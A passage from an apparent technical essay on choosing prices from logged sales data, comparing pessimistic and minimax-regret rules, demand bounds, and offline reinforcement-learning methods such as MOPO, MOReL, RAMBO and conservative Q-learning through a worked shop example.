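True demand satisfies all four assumptions, and the stronger ones greatly reduce how much revenue the shop could be missing by staying at 12. If we assume only that demand is monotone, the shop earns at least 30 per cent of what the best higher price could bring. That minimum rises to 72 per cent if we assume demand is regular, 91 per cent under the hazard-rate condition and 96 per cent if we assume demand is concave.

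None of the four gives a lower limit above zero at any price beyond 12, because under all of them every remaining customer could stop buying just above that price. A policy that chose the price with the highest upper limit would charge 40, 40, 19 and 15 in the four cases and earn nothing in three of them.

Between logged prices, the hazard-rate condition restricts demand much more tightly than monotonicity alone. At a price of 11, it limits demand to between 94.9 and 95.3, rather than 90 to 100. But these limits are calculated from averages over 50 weeks at each logged price, which have standard errors of 2.8, so sampling error is much larger than the interval.

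Allouah and colleagues used such bounds to work out how much revenue a seller can guarantee when it knows what share of customers bought at a single past price. They measure this as a share of the most the seller could have earned with full knowledge of demand. If demand is assumed only to be monotone, and customers' willingness to pay has no known maximum, no pricing method can guarantee any positive share, because a few customers willing to pay enormous sums could account for nearly all the possible revenue. The other assumptions guarantee the following shares to a seller who sets one price.

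| Share of customers who bought | Hazard rate never falls | Regular |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| 25% | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 58.7% | 25.0% |

If half of the customers bought at a price of 10, the seller can guarantee 85 per cent of the best possible revenue by charging about 8.52. In one of the worst cases, every customer would pay 10 or very slightly less, so the best revenue is almost 10 per customer and the seller earns 8.52. The guarantee is lower when 75 per cent bought, because the observed price may be far below what most customers would pay. The shop cannot use this table to find its own guarantee, because its log records how many people bought but not how many saw the price and left.

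*Fast Revenue Maximization* (Bahamou, Besbes and Mouchtaki, 2024) extends the analysis to several observed prices. It proves that a price can be the best only if the upper limit on its revenue is at least the highest revenue already observed. Under regularity, the prices that could be best form a single interval around the best observed price. For the shop, that interval runs from about 11.6 to 40, so regularity rules out all the low prices that monotonicity allowed but none of the high ones.

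### When demand really does rise, or only appears to

Customers who cannot judge a product's quality may take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Suppose the shop had also charged 5 for as many weeks as its other prices, and sold only 60 units a week because people assumed something was wrong with the product. The averages at 5, 8, 10 and 12 would be 60, 110, 100 and 90. Isotonic regression would merge the first two into 85, which is below 100, so it would merge again and give 90 at all four prices. A line constrained to a slope of zero or less would also be flat at 90. The constraint would erase a real fall in demand between 8 and 12, and the price chosen using the linear simulator would move from 15 to 40. The analyst could avoid this by applying the constraint only to prices above 8.

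Stockpiling can bias a simulator even when it satisfies the constraint. Suppose the shop alternates weekly between prices of 8 and 12, and customers use each week at 8 to buy 20 units they would otherwise have bought the following week. The log shows 130 sales at 8 and 70 at 12, and the fitted line is 250 − 15*p*. The policy charges 8.33, where the simulator predicts revenue of 1,042. If the shop kept that price permanently, customers would have no reason to stock up, and it would earn about 903, compared with 1,080 at a permanent price of 12. Bian and colleagues rule this out by assuming that demand at a given price does not depend on what happened in earlier periods.

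Confounding is probably the more common problem. Garg and colleagues report that price and demand often fail to move in opposite directions in retail data, so machine-learning models frequently infer positive elasticities. They attribute this to seasonal variation and customers' preferences. The constraint itself only rules out positive elasticities, though their network learns from many items at once, so sales of other products may help correct an item's estimate.

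In the earlier confounded log, sales were 90 at a price of 8 in quiet weeks and 110 at a price of 12 in busy ones. A line fitted to this log and constrained not to slope upward is flat at 100. At a price of 40, it predicts revenue of 4,000 instead of the unconstrained line's 10,000, but the policy still charges 40, where nobody would buy. With 50 weeks at each price, the difference of 20 in sales is five standard errors, too large to dismiss as noise. An analyst would notice the problem from the unconstrained line's upward slope but might miss it after seeing only the constrained line.

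The same applies to bounds. If the analyst bounded demand at a price of 10 using the averages on either side, the lower limit would be 110 and the upper limit 90, so no value could satisfy both. Limits can cross slightly because of sampling error, but a large crossing is evidence of confounding or of demand that truly rises with price. Some methods remove this warning. *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020), for example, derives bounds that allow for some error in the model and proves that, for a single good, they slope downwards even when the observed purchases do not.

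Milder confounding is harder to detect because the fitted line still slopes downwards. Suppose demand were 142 − 5*p* in quiet weeks and 158 − 5*p* in busy ones. If the price were 8 in quiet weeks and 12 in busy ones, sales would be 102 and 98, and the fitted line would be 110 − *p*. The constraint would have no effect on this line, even though it is far too shallow. The policy would charge 40 and expect revenue of 2,800.

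Monotonicity can be used in a way that confounding does not invalidate. *Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski, 1997) applies the assumption to each individual's response before averaging, and assumes nothing about how people came to receive their treatments. For the shop, each week is an individual and its price is the treatment. In the log with sales of 90 and 110, a quiet week that sold 90 units at 8 would have sold between 0 and 90 at 12, while the busy weeks sold 110 at that price. If half of all weeks are quiet, average demand at 12 lies between 55 and 100, which includes the true value of 90. By the same reasoning, average demand at prices above 12 could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

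## How should a price be chosen when the data only bound its demand?

If demand never rises with price, the shop's log implies that weekly revenue at a price of 14 would be between 0 and 1,260. At 12, the shop earns 1,080. More sales at 8, 10 and 12 will not show whether 14 is better, so the shop needs a rule for choosing between a known revenue and a range of possible revenues.

### Two rules for comparing intervals

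The pessimistic rule picks the price with the highest lower limit on revenue. A second rule, which statisticians call minimax regret, picks the price with the smallest worst-case regret. A price's worst-case regret is the highest revenue that any other price could earn minus the lowest revenue that this price could earn. Bian and colleagues call the second rule opportunistic, because it can choose a price with a poor lower limit if the upper limit is high enough.

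Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. Suppose price A earns between 700 and 900 and price B earns between 500 and 1,400. Under pessimism, the firm picks A, because 700 is more than 500. But A could earn as much as 1,400 − 700 = 700 less than B, while B could earn at most 900 − 500 = 400 less than A, so under the opportunistic rule the firm picks B. Bian and colleagues suggest that a small firm at risk of bankruptcy may prefer pessimism and a firm with more resources may prefer the opportunistic rule.

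### How the price list changes the choice

Suppose the shop's system accepts only the prices 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 40. To keep the test simple, we ignore sampling error in the three logged averages.

| Price | Lowest revenue | Highest revenue | Worst-case regret | Worst-case regret with 39 added | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 880 | 880 | 2,720 | 2,720 | 880 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
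| 12 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 2,520 | 2,520 | 1,080 |
| 14 | 0 | 1,260 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,120 |
| 16 | 0 | 1,440 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 640 |
| 18 | 0 | 1,620 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 39 | 0 | 3,510 | – | 3,600 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 3,510 | 0 |

Under pessimism, the shop charges 12 and earns only 40 a week less than it could have at a price of 14. Under the opportunistic rule, it charges 40 and nobody buys. A shop that charges 12 might be missing revenue of 3,600 at a price of 40. A shop that charges 40 might earn nothing, but the most it could have earned at another price is 1,800, at a price of 20.

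Adding 39 to the list of accepted prices changes the opportunistic choice from 40 to 12. Although 39 is not chosen, it could earn 3,510, which raises the worst-case regret of charging 40. For this log, the rule picks the highest price on the list if it is more than 12 above the next highest, and otherwise picks 12. The choice therefore depends on how someone spaced the prices in a settings file, not on customer behaviour.

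Decision theorists expect a rule to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option should not change the choice among the existing ones. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that researchers have known since Savage's original paper of 1951 that minimax regret can violate this condition. Pessimism satisfies it because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, choosing by the worst case never reorders the existing options when others are added or removed.

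*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends the violation against a critique that Chernoff made in 1954, arguing that an axiom of this kind is not in itself a good test of a decision rule. It adds that a unique minimax-regret choice is always undominated, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. The price of 40 passes this test because it would be by far the best price if 90 customers a week were willing to pay it, but that gives the shop little reassurance.

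Part of the problem comes from treating each price's interval separately. The worst-case regret of 3,600 at a price of 20 assumes that nobody buys at 20 while 90 customers buy at 40, which monotonicity rules out. If we exclude such combinations, 20 and 40 tie with a worst-case regret of 1,800 on the original list, and 20 and 39 tie on the longer one. With every price up to 40 available, the rule picks 20. Excluding these combinations makes the choice less sensitive to which prices are listed, but the shop still sells nothing.

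Tighter upper limits help more. Under any of the shape assumptions in the previous section (regular demand, a hazard rate that never falls, or concave demand), no price up to 40 can earn more than 1,500. The worst-case regret of charging 12 is then at most 420, while that of any higher price is still at least 1,080, because the higher price might sell nothing. The opportunistic rule therefore picks 12 from either list.

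A firm could also divide its weeks or its branches between two prices. Manski shows that minimax regret favours such a division when the two intervals overlap, and gives the share for each option. For prices of 12 and 40, the share at 40 is

(3,600 − 1,080) / [(3,600 − 1,080) + (1,080 − 0)] = 0.7

The worst-case regret falls to 756 a week, whichever price turns out to be better. In reality, the shop would earn an average of 324 a week, all from the 30 per cent of weeks when it charges 12. A shop that could react would stop charging 40 after one week without sales, so the formula suits a firm that has to commit in advance. Bian and colleagues note that the best opportunistic policy can be random, but they consider only policies that set a single price in each situation.

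### Bounding the whole distribution of demand

When stock is limited, the firm needs limits on the whole distribution of demand. Bian and colleagues start with each logged price *a* and compute the share of weeks at that price in which no more than *d* customers wanted to buy. This is an estimate of *F*(*d* | *a*), so a high value means low demand. They then add and subtract a margin of

*c* √(log *N* / *N*(*a*))

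where *N* is the number of logged seasons, *N*(*a*) is the number that used price *a* in the week in question, and *c* is a constant. The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between an observed distribution and the true one.

When a price is missing from the log, the method sets its upper limit on *F* to the lowest upper limit among higher logged prices, and its lower limit to the highest lower limit among lower logged prices. If no higher price was logged, the method sets the upper limit to 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is a small positive constant. If no lower price was logged, it sets the lower limit to *ε*.

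The margins can be wide. With 50 weeks of data at a price and 95 per cent confidence, the inequality gives a margin of about 0.19. If demand at a price of 12 is normal with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20, the lower limit on expected sales is about 67. Subtracting two standard errors from the average would give about 84. The limit is lower because the margin allows for a 19 per cent chance that nobody buys. Among the logged prices, 12 is still the pessimistic choice, but the guaranteed revenue at that price falls from 1,080 to about 810.

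Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, handle sampling error differently in a one-period pricing problem. They bound demand by assuming that each customer chooses consistently. In their example, a seller has observed customers' choices between two goods at two combinations of prices and is considering a third. Of the 21 possible patterns of choice, 16 are consistent. A computer searches for the mix of those 16 patterns that matches the observed choices and gives the lowest revenue at the new prices.

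They then repeat the search with many plausible values of the observed choice shares and average the results, instead of taking the bottom of a confidence interval. For the shop, this would leave guaranteed revenue of about 1,080 at a price of 12. Christensen and colleagues prove that averaging can give better decisions than calculating the worst case once from the best estimates, because a worst case can change abruptly when an estimate changes slightly.

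Both methods require data on how much customers wanted to buy. When a shop runs out of stock, its records show only that demand was at least as high as sales. For such records, Bian and colleagues propose the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from survival analysis that treats the sales at each sell-out as a lower bound on demand. The rest of their procedure stays the same.

### Working backwards through the season

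The method replaces the true distribution in the rewritten Bellman equation for limited stock with a trial distribution *F*. Each *F*(*d*) must stay within its limits, and *F*(*d*) cannot fall as *d* rises. The value of charging a price is linear in these numbers, so finding its minimum is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

The worst case can be low or high demand, depending on the price. Suppose the shop has one unit left, which will be worth 10 next week if it doesn't sell, and the probability of no customer this week, *F*(0), is between 0.3 and 0.6. At a price of 12, the value of the unit is 12 − 2*F*(0), which is lowest when *F*(0) is 0.6, at 10.80. At a price of 8, the value is 8 + 2*F*(0), which is lowest when *F*(0) is 0.3, at 8.60. High demand is the worst case at a price of 8 because selling the unit then brings in 2 less than keeping it until next week.

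The pessimistic method works backwards from the last week in the usual way, but it counts each price at its lowest possible value. For each stock level, it picks the price with the highest of these values and records that figure as the value of the stock. The opportunistic method finds both the lowest and the highest possible value of each price and picks the price with the smallest worst-case regret, but it still records that price's lowest value as the value of the stock.

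With the original price list and no sampling error, the shop with 120 units to sell over two weeks earns nothing in either week under the opportunistic method. The method picks a price of 40 in the second week at every stock level. The lowest value of that choice is zero, so in the first week the method treats leftover stock as worthless and picks 40 again. The pessimistic method picks 12 in both weeks and correctly predicts total revenue of 1,440.

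Working backwards ensures that the firm will still agree with the plan when each week arrives. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that rules chosen in advance for their worst-case regret often lack this property, because a decision-maker may reasonably want to depart from them after seeing the data. The drawback of consistency here is that the opportunistic method minimises a regret recalculated each week, which can differ from the worst-case regret for the whole season.

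### Which missing prices pessimism can pick

Bian and colleagues prove that, under pessimism, a missing price never ranks above the higher logged price that supplies its upper limit on *F*. In the shop, demand at 11 could be as low as the 90 units sold at 12, which would bring in 990 instead of 1,080. The same argument works with limited stock, because selling the same number of units at a higher price always earns more. The result holds even when the missing price is the best one. The shop's 11 is worse than 12, but if demand at 11 were 99, the shop would lose 9 a week by staying at 12.

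Above the highest logged price, the data provide no lower limit on demand. The method gets one only by assuming that, at any price, each unit in stock has at least a probability of *ε* of selling, so the choice of price depends on *ε*. Bian and colleagues present the ability to pick a price in this range as an advantage over ordinary pessimism, since the highest prices are the most likely to be missing from the data.

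Suppose the shop has 100 units in stock and *ε* is 0.02. Expected sales are at least 0.02 × 100 = 2 at every price, because the shop is assumed to have a 2 per cent chance of selling out however much it charges. Guaranteed expected revenue is therefore 2*p*, which exceeds the 1,080 available at a price of 12 once the price is above 540. If the system had no maximum price, a rule designed to be cautious would raise the price indefinitely.

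The shop's price limit of 40 prevents this with 100 units in stock, since two sales at that price bring in only 80. But with more than 1,350 units, the assumed floor exceeds 27 sales and the pessimistic rule gives a price of 40, even though demand has not changed and the shop could not sell a tenth of that stock in a week at a price of 12. Setting *ε* to zero above the logged prices would remove both this effect and the claimed advantage.

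When stock is limited, a very high price can be a sound choice under a pessimistic rule. Suppose a shop has 60 units and knows from its log that it can sell all of them next week at 20, perhaps because of a festival. Selling them at 12 this week would bring in 720. Setting the price at 40 this week might sell nothing, but it guarantees at least 1,200 because any units left over will sell next week at 20.

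Bian and colleagues also consider limiting how fast the value of a price can change as the price changes. In the shop, the limit would have to be at least 360 in revenue per unit of price, because true revenue falls that steeply just below 18. A limit of 360 would guarantee revenue of at least 720 at a price of 13 and nothing from 15 upwards. Since the guarantee always declines with distance from a logged price, a pessimistic policy would still stay at 12.

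### The two parts of the regret bound

The theorem for the pessimistic method rests on a short argument, which is easiest to follow for a single week. Let *R*(*p*) be the true revenue at price *p* and *L*(*p*) its lower limit. If *b* is the best price and *c* is the price the method picks, then

*R*(*b*) − *R*(*c*) ≤ *R*(*b*) − *L*(*c*) ≤ *R*(*b*) − *L*(*b*)

The first step holds because *L*(*c*) is no higher than *R*(*c*), and the second because the method picked the price with the highest lower limit. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the method undervalues the best price, however badly it undervalues the others. Over a season, the same reasoning applies to each week, averaged over the stock levels that the best policy would reach.

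Bian and colleagues divide this amount into two parts. The first applies when the log includes the best price. It is proportional to √(log *N* / *N*(*a*)), weighted by how much more often that price and stock level occur together under the best policy than under the behaviour policy, and it shrinks towards zero as the log grows. The second applies when the best price is missing from the log. It depends on the gap in expected sales between the nearest logged prices on either side, which more data of the same kind cannot close.

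If the shop's best price were 11, the permanent part would correspond to a gap of 10 units, the difference between sales at 10 and 12. The true best price is 14, and no higher price was logged, so the gap is all 90 units sold at 12. The argument above then limits the regret only to 1,120, the whole revenue at 14, while the actual regret is 40. The theorem's bound is attainable in a market where demand at 12 is known and demand at 14 could be anything from 0 to 90. The firm therefore cannot rule out regret as large as the bound, although the bound does not describe what usually happens.

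A second theorem states the same bound for the opportunistic method, including that regret vanishes with more data whenever the log covers the best price. A numerical example from Bian and colleagues shows that this cannot be right in general. A firm has data at a price of 10, where average demand is 5, but none at 8, where average demand is 6. The firm knows only that demand cannot exceed 10. The better price is 10, which earns 50, compared with 48 at a price of 8.

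With unlimited data, the firm knows that demand at 10 is 5, so demand at 8 lies between 5 and 10. Charging 10 could cost the firm up to 80 − 50 = 30, while charging 8 could cost at most 50 − 40 = 10, so the opportunistic rule picks 8. It then loses 2 in every period, however large the log becomes. If the shop's list contained only 8, 10, 12 and 40, the log would include the best price, but the rule would pick 40 and lose 1,080 every week.

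The proof does not cover the case where the rule picks the strongest rival to the best price. A weaker guarantee holds for a single week. If the intervals are correct, the true regret cannot exceed the smallest worst-case regret, which is 1,800 for the shop's original list.

### Simulated seasons and airline tickets

The opportunistic method did much better in simulations than in the shop. Bian and colleagues generated logs of 50 seasons for a seller with 15 units of stock and prices from 1 to 10, using four behaviour policies that each left out different prices. In these simulations, it consistently beat the competing methods.

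An earlier version of the study used 20 logged seasons of four periods, with 15 units of stock and prices of 8, 9 and 10, at which average demand was 6, 4 and 2.5. Three of the logs each lacked one price, a fourth came from the best possible policy, and a fifth came from the worst. The opportunistic method performed best on every log except the one from the best possible policy, where all the methods did well. The new pessimistic method did only modestly better than a standard version that ignored missing prices.

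In that simulation, prices missing from the log were often worth charging. When stock was plentiful, a price of 8 earned 48 per period, compared with 36 at 9 and 25 at 10, but a pessimistic policy could not choose 8 if the log lacked it. None of the available prices resembled the price of 40 in the shop, which was far above the data and had no demand. The opportunistic results also varied most when 8 was missing. Bian and colleagues suspect the cause was their upper limit on demand at that price, which they had set at 1.5 times the highest demand in the log.

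They also tested non-monotone demand over ten periods. In one test, demand fell as the price rose to 5, increased between 5 and 7, and then fell again. The opportunistic method still came first with all four behaviour policies. In another test, demand fell until the price reached 8, then jumped slightly and stayed level. The opportunistic method came first with only one of the four policies and fell behind with another, while the new pessimistic method remained reliable.

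The most realistic test used 179 sequences of airline ticket sales, each with ten periods. Prices ranged from 149 to 1,272, and Bian and colleagues treated the price 757 as missing. There was very little data for some of the higher prices.

| Price | Periods observed | Total demand | Average demand | Revenue per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 383 | 305 | 171 | 0.56 | 214 |
| 642 | 18 | 5 | 0.28 | 180 |
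| 757 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 379 |
| 901 | 13 | 3 | 0.23 | 207 |
| 1,272 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 318 |

The opportunistic policy charges 1,272 in 85 of the 90 combinations of period and remaining stock. It charges the missing price of 757 in only two, both with one ticket left near the end. The study compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method that lowers the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. CQL's policy charges 1,272 in 73 of the 90 combinations and never charges 757.

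The researchers scored the policies in a Poisson model, a standard model for counts, calibrated on the same ticket data. If demand follows the averages above in every period and the seller starts with nine tickets, the opportunistic policy earns about 5 per cent more than CQL's policy. Nearly all of that lead comes from CQL's policy cutting the price to 383 at a few stock levels, such as eight tickets in the second period. The missing price contributes almost nothing, since a seller charging 1,272 sells only about 2.5 tickets in ten periods and rarely gets down to the last one.

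The estimated revenue at a price of 1,272 is based on four tickets sold over 16 periods. If two fewer had sold, the estimate would have been 159 per period, well below the 214 at a price of 383. A policy that picked 1,272 because sales in those periods were lucky would also score well in a model calibrated on them, so the score does not protect against the winner's curse.

There is even less evidence for a price of 757, where the average demand of 0.50 comes from one ticket sold in two periods. If demand never rises with price, demand at the neighbouring prices of 642 and 901 implies an average between 0.23 and 0.28 at 757, which gives revenue of about 175 to 210 per period. A scoring model that used the 0.50 would estimate that a policy earns 379 per period by charging 757, more than at any other price in the data.

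## Can training make the policy avoid what the simulator does not know?

The bounds on the shop's demand came from assumptions about how customers respond to price. Much of the work on learning from fixed data makes no such assumptions and instead changes the training to steer the policy away from choices for which the model has little data. Some methods lower the reward for those choices or end the simulated run when the policy makes one. Others train the policy against a deliberately unfavourable model, or lower the estimated value of actions missing from the log.

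Researchers developed most of these methods for robots and tested them on D4RL, a public collection of logged data from simulated robots. None of its tasks involves customers or prices. Its scores run from roughly 0, for a policy that moves at random, to 100, for an expert.

### A penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* with

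*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λu*(*s*, *a*)

where *u* is an estimate of the model's error and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train on the reduced reward.

The argument for the method starts from an identity much like the one behind the simulation lemma, but this one sums the model's errors along the policy's simulated path instead of its real one. If the penalty is at least as large as the error for every state and action, a policy's penalised value never exceeds its real value. Yu and colleagues call an estimate *u* admissible if it is never smaller than the distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. The multiplier *λ* converts that distance into lost value. If the distance is total variation, *λ* in the theory is *γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the largest possible reward, or nine times that reward when *γ* is 0.9.

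Let *J*(*π*) be the real value of policy *π*, and *U*(*π*) the total of *u* along its simulated path. With an admissible estimate, the policy π̂ that training produces satisfies

*J*(π̂) ≥ *J*(*π*) − 2*λU*(*π*) for every policy *π*

The real value of π̂ is at least its penalised value, which is at least the penalised value of *π* because training maximised penalised value. The penalised value of *π* can be below its real value by *λU*(*π*) because of the penalty, and by up to the same amount again if the model underestimates *π*. The behaviour policy stays close to the data, where *u* should be small, so π̂ should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy.

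The theory assumes the reward is known, but Yu and colleagues extend it to estimated rewards by treating the reward as part of the next state. In the shop, a perfect penalty would be zero for prices up to 14 and 225 at a price of 15. The policy would then charge 14 and earn 1,120, the most it could earn.

Nobody can compute that penalty from the log, so MOPO fits several neural networks, each of which predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation. It sets *u* to the largest predicted standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of *u* has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave *λ* for the user to choose.

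In pricing, a predicted standard deviation mostly measures how much sales vary from week to week, not how little the firm knows about demand. Suppose the shop's networks correctly learned that weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20, and predicted the same at every price. The standard deviation of revenue would be 20*p*, and the penalised revenue, *p*(150 − 5*p*) − 20*λp*, would be highest at 15 − 2*λ*. A *λ* of 0.5 gives 14, but only by luck. If demand followed the line at every price, the best price would be 15, and the same penalty would still move the policy to 14.

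MOPO improved on its starting point, the method of Janner and colleagues, which has no penalty, by scoring higher on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. The exception was a dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, where MOPO scored 23.7, the unpenalised method 56.0 and plain imitation of the logged actions 111.9. With the penalty, the policy could still go beyond its data. Trained on logs of a robot running, with a new reward for jumping, MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode and 2,971 without the penalty.

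### Ending the simulation

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state–action pairs into known and unknown. A detector labels a pair known only if it can guarantee that the model's next-state probabilities are within a total variation distance *α* of the true ones. When the policy chooses an unknown pair, the simulation moves permanently to a state called HALT, where the policy receives a reward of −*κ* at every step.

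If *κ* equals *R*, the largest possible size of a reward, a policy's value in this altered model can exceed its real value only by an amount that shrinks as the model improves on the known pairs. The policy's regret has a further term that better estimates on those pairs do not remove:

2*R*/(1 − *γ*) × E[*γ*^*T*]

Here *T* is the step at which the best policy first makes an unknown choice. The term is small if that happens late. In the shop, the best policy charges 14 in the first week, so *T* is zero if the detector flags that price. The term then equals the largest possible difference between any two policies, so the theorem does not narrow down how much revenue the shop is missing.

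Kidambi and colleagues note that a detector can flag pairs for which the model is accurate. The shop's line is exactly right at 13 and 14, but the shop cannot be sure of that from its log.

In practice, the detector compares several fitted models and marks a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a set threshold, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both describe. MOReL had the best results on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, while the best earlier method led on 5. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has one advantage over this cut-off, which is that it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

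### Models that are wrong together

Most of these methods use an ensemble, which is a set of models fitted to the same problem, and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of error. Suppose the shop's analyst fits five straight lines to different random samples of the log. All five predict 100 sales at a price of 10, and their slopes are −4.8, −4.9, −5, −5.1 and −5.2. At a price of 15, they predict between 74 and 76 sales, but the true figure is 60.

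The five lines agree because they share an extrapolation rule, and more data of the same kind would only make them agree more closely.

At a price of 15, the lines differ by 2 units, or 30 in revenue, while the middle line overestimates revenue by 225. The analyst could enlarge the penalty by raising *λ*. The results below assume that the simulator uses the middle line and that *u* is the gap between the highest and lowest revenue predictions.

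| *λ* | Penalty at a price of 15 | Price chosen | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 900 |
| 1 | 30 | 14.26 | 1,067 |
| 1.39 | 42 | 14 | 1,120 |
| 7.5 | 225 | 11.25 | 1,055 |
| 18.75 | 563 | 10 | 1,000 |

A *λ* of 7.5 covers the error at a price of 15, but covering it at 18 takes a *λ* of 18.75, because the error there is larger relative to the disagreement. The guarantee holds at every price only when *λ* is at least 18.75, and by that point the policy charges 10, where the lines cross and the penalty is zero. The shop would earn 80 a week less than it already does at 12. The multiplier enlarges the penalty at every price, including those where the line is correct. A *λ* of about 1.39 would be ideal, but it can't be determined from the log.

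An ensemble works better here if its members extrapolate differently. At a price of 15, the straight line, the exponential curve, the constant-elasticity curve and the flat rule predict 75, 78, 82 and 90 sales. If the analyst kept the line as the simulator and used the gap between the highest and lowest predictions as *u*, with a *λ* of 1, the policy would charge about 12.40 and earn about 1,090. The penalty still does not bound the line's error, because at a price of 18 the gap is 30 units and the error is 60. All four models predict too many sales at both 15 and 18, so even the members of a varied ensemble can all err in the same direction.

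Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such penalties track a model's real errors. They trained policies without a penalty and kept the five whose performance the model most overestimated. They then replayed those policies' simulated steps in the true physics simulator and compared each penalty with the actual error.

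The best penalty was the ensemble's overall standard deviation. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it tracked the error less closely on runs where the policy had exploited the model, with a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.82 on logged data from other policies. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.79 in both cases. Lu and colleagues also found that successful penalties can be small far from the logged data.

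Even a good rank correlation would not make a penalty admissible, because it shows only that the penalty tends to rise with the error. The disagreement among the five lines also tends to rise with the error, yet at 15 it is 7.5 times too small.

*SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a classifier trained to distinguish logged transitions from simulated ones, and lowers the reward for transitions that look simulated. In the shop, the classifier could identify every simulated week at 14 or 15 by its price alone, so the method would penalise unfamiliar prices whether or not the predicted sales were right. The method also adds a bonus for departing from the behaviour policy, because Luo and colleagues find that staying close to it slows learning. A firm worried about unsupported prices would have reason to leave that bonus out.

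### Training against an unfavourable model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty. They treat training as a game in which the policy tries to raise its value and the model tries to lower it. The policy solves

max over *π* of [min over *T̂* of *V*(*π*, *T̂*)]

where *V*(*π*, *T̂*) is the policy's value in model *T̂*. The model must stay close to the best-fitting one on the logged data, measured by the average squared total variation distance. There is no limit on how far it can move elsewhere.

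The algorithm alternates between improving the policy in the current model and shifting the model's probabilities towards outcomes that are worse than expected for the policy. A second term in the model update keeps the model accurate on the logged data. If the set of allowed models contains the true model, the policy's worst-case value over that set is a lower bound on its real value.

In the shop example, the result depends on which demand curves the model can represent. If it can represent any curve, the worst one has no sales at prices above 12, so the policy keeps the price at 12, as it did under interval-based pessimism.

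Suppose the model can represent only straight lines, and its slope can be anything within two standard errors of the estimate, while sales at 10 stay at 100. With 50 weeks at each price, the standard error is 1 and the worst slope is −7. The policy then charges 12.14 and earns 1,084. With 25 times as many weeks, the worst slope is −5.4, and the policy charges 14.26 and earns 1,067. With unlimited data, it charges 15 and earns 900. More data narrows the range of slopes, which makes the worst case less pessimistic, but it does not correct the model's shape. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the true process belongs to the family of models considered, and true demand is not a straight line.

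Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, found that RAMBO is also hard to tune. Its original settings give the adversarial term a weight of only 0.0003. On one HalfCheetah dataset, weights up to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated values. At 0.05, the estimates diverged to very large negative numbers, and at 0.1 the training updates grew out of control.

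Their replacement, ROMI, controls the pessimism through a distance *ξ*. For each logged transition, it samples states within *ξ* of the observed next state and finds the one with the lowest estimated value. It then trains the model to predict a next state with about that value. If a shop has 60 units left for its last week and *ξ* is 5 units, the target is the value of 55 units. On the fitted line, that is 1,045, compared with 1,080 for 60 units. A second part of the method reweights the logged transitions so that the model also predicts what happened.

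Qiao and colleagues prove that ROMI's value estimates exceed the true values by at most *γε*₁/(1 − *γ*), where *ε*₁ is the largest error the model makes when it extends this rule from logged choices to simulated ones. A pricing firm does not know *ε*₁ at prices it has never charged. The bound also does not account for errors in the reward. In the shop that restocks every week, the next state is always the same, so pessimism about that state would leave the price at 15.

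ROMI scored significantly higher than RAMBO on two offline benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL. It also matched or beat other leading methods on the datasets where RAMBO is usually weak.

### Lowering the value of missing actions

Conservative Q-learning, the method that Bian and colleagues used as a comparison on airline tickets, needs no simulator. It learns the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action directly from the log. In the form that Rawat gives, it minimises

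*α* × (average of log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average of *Q* at the logged actions) + ½ × (average squared error in the Bellman equation)

The first average acts as a soft maximum over all actions, so minimising it pushes down the highest values. The second holds up the values of actions in the log. The constant *α* sets the strength of the effect.

For the restocking shop, the solution can be written out. Let *R*(*p*) be average logged revenue at price *p*, and *f*(*p*) the fraction of logged weeks at that price. Let *m*(*p*) be exp *Q*(*p*) divided by the sum of exp *Q* over all prices. If the method stores a separate value for each price, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

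*Q*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − *α*[*m*(*p*)/*f*(*p*) − 1]

Training lowers a price's estimated value if its share *m*, which grows with that value, exceeds *f*, its share of the log. The reduction is therefore largest for prices with high estimated values and few logged weeks. If a price never appears in the log, *f* is zero and no finite value minimises the loss, because a lower value always reduces it further. The shop's policy would therefore pick 12 from the logged prices of 8, 10 and 12, and never consider 14. A neural network excludes missing prices less strictly, because its estimates for them also depend on how it generalises from the logged ones.

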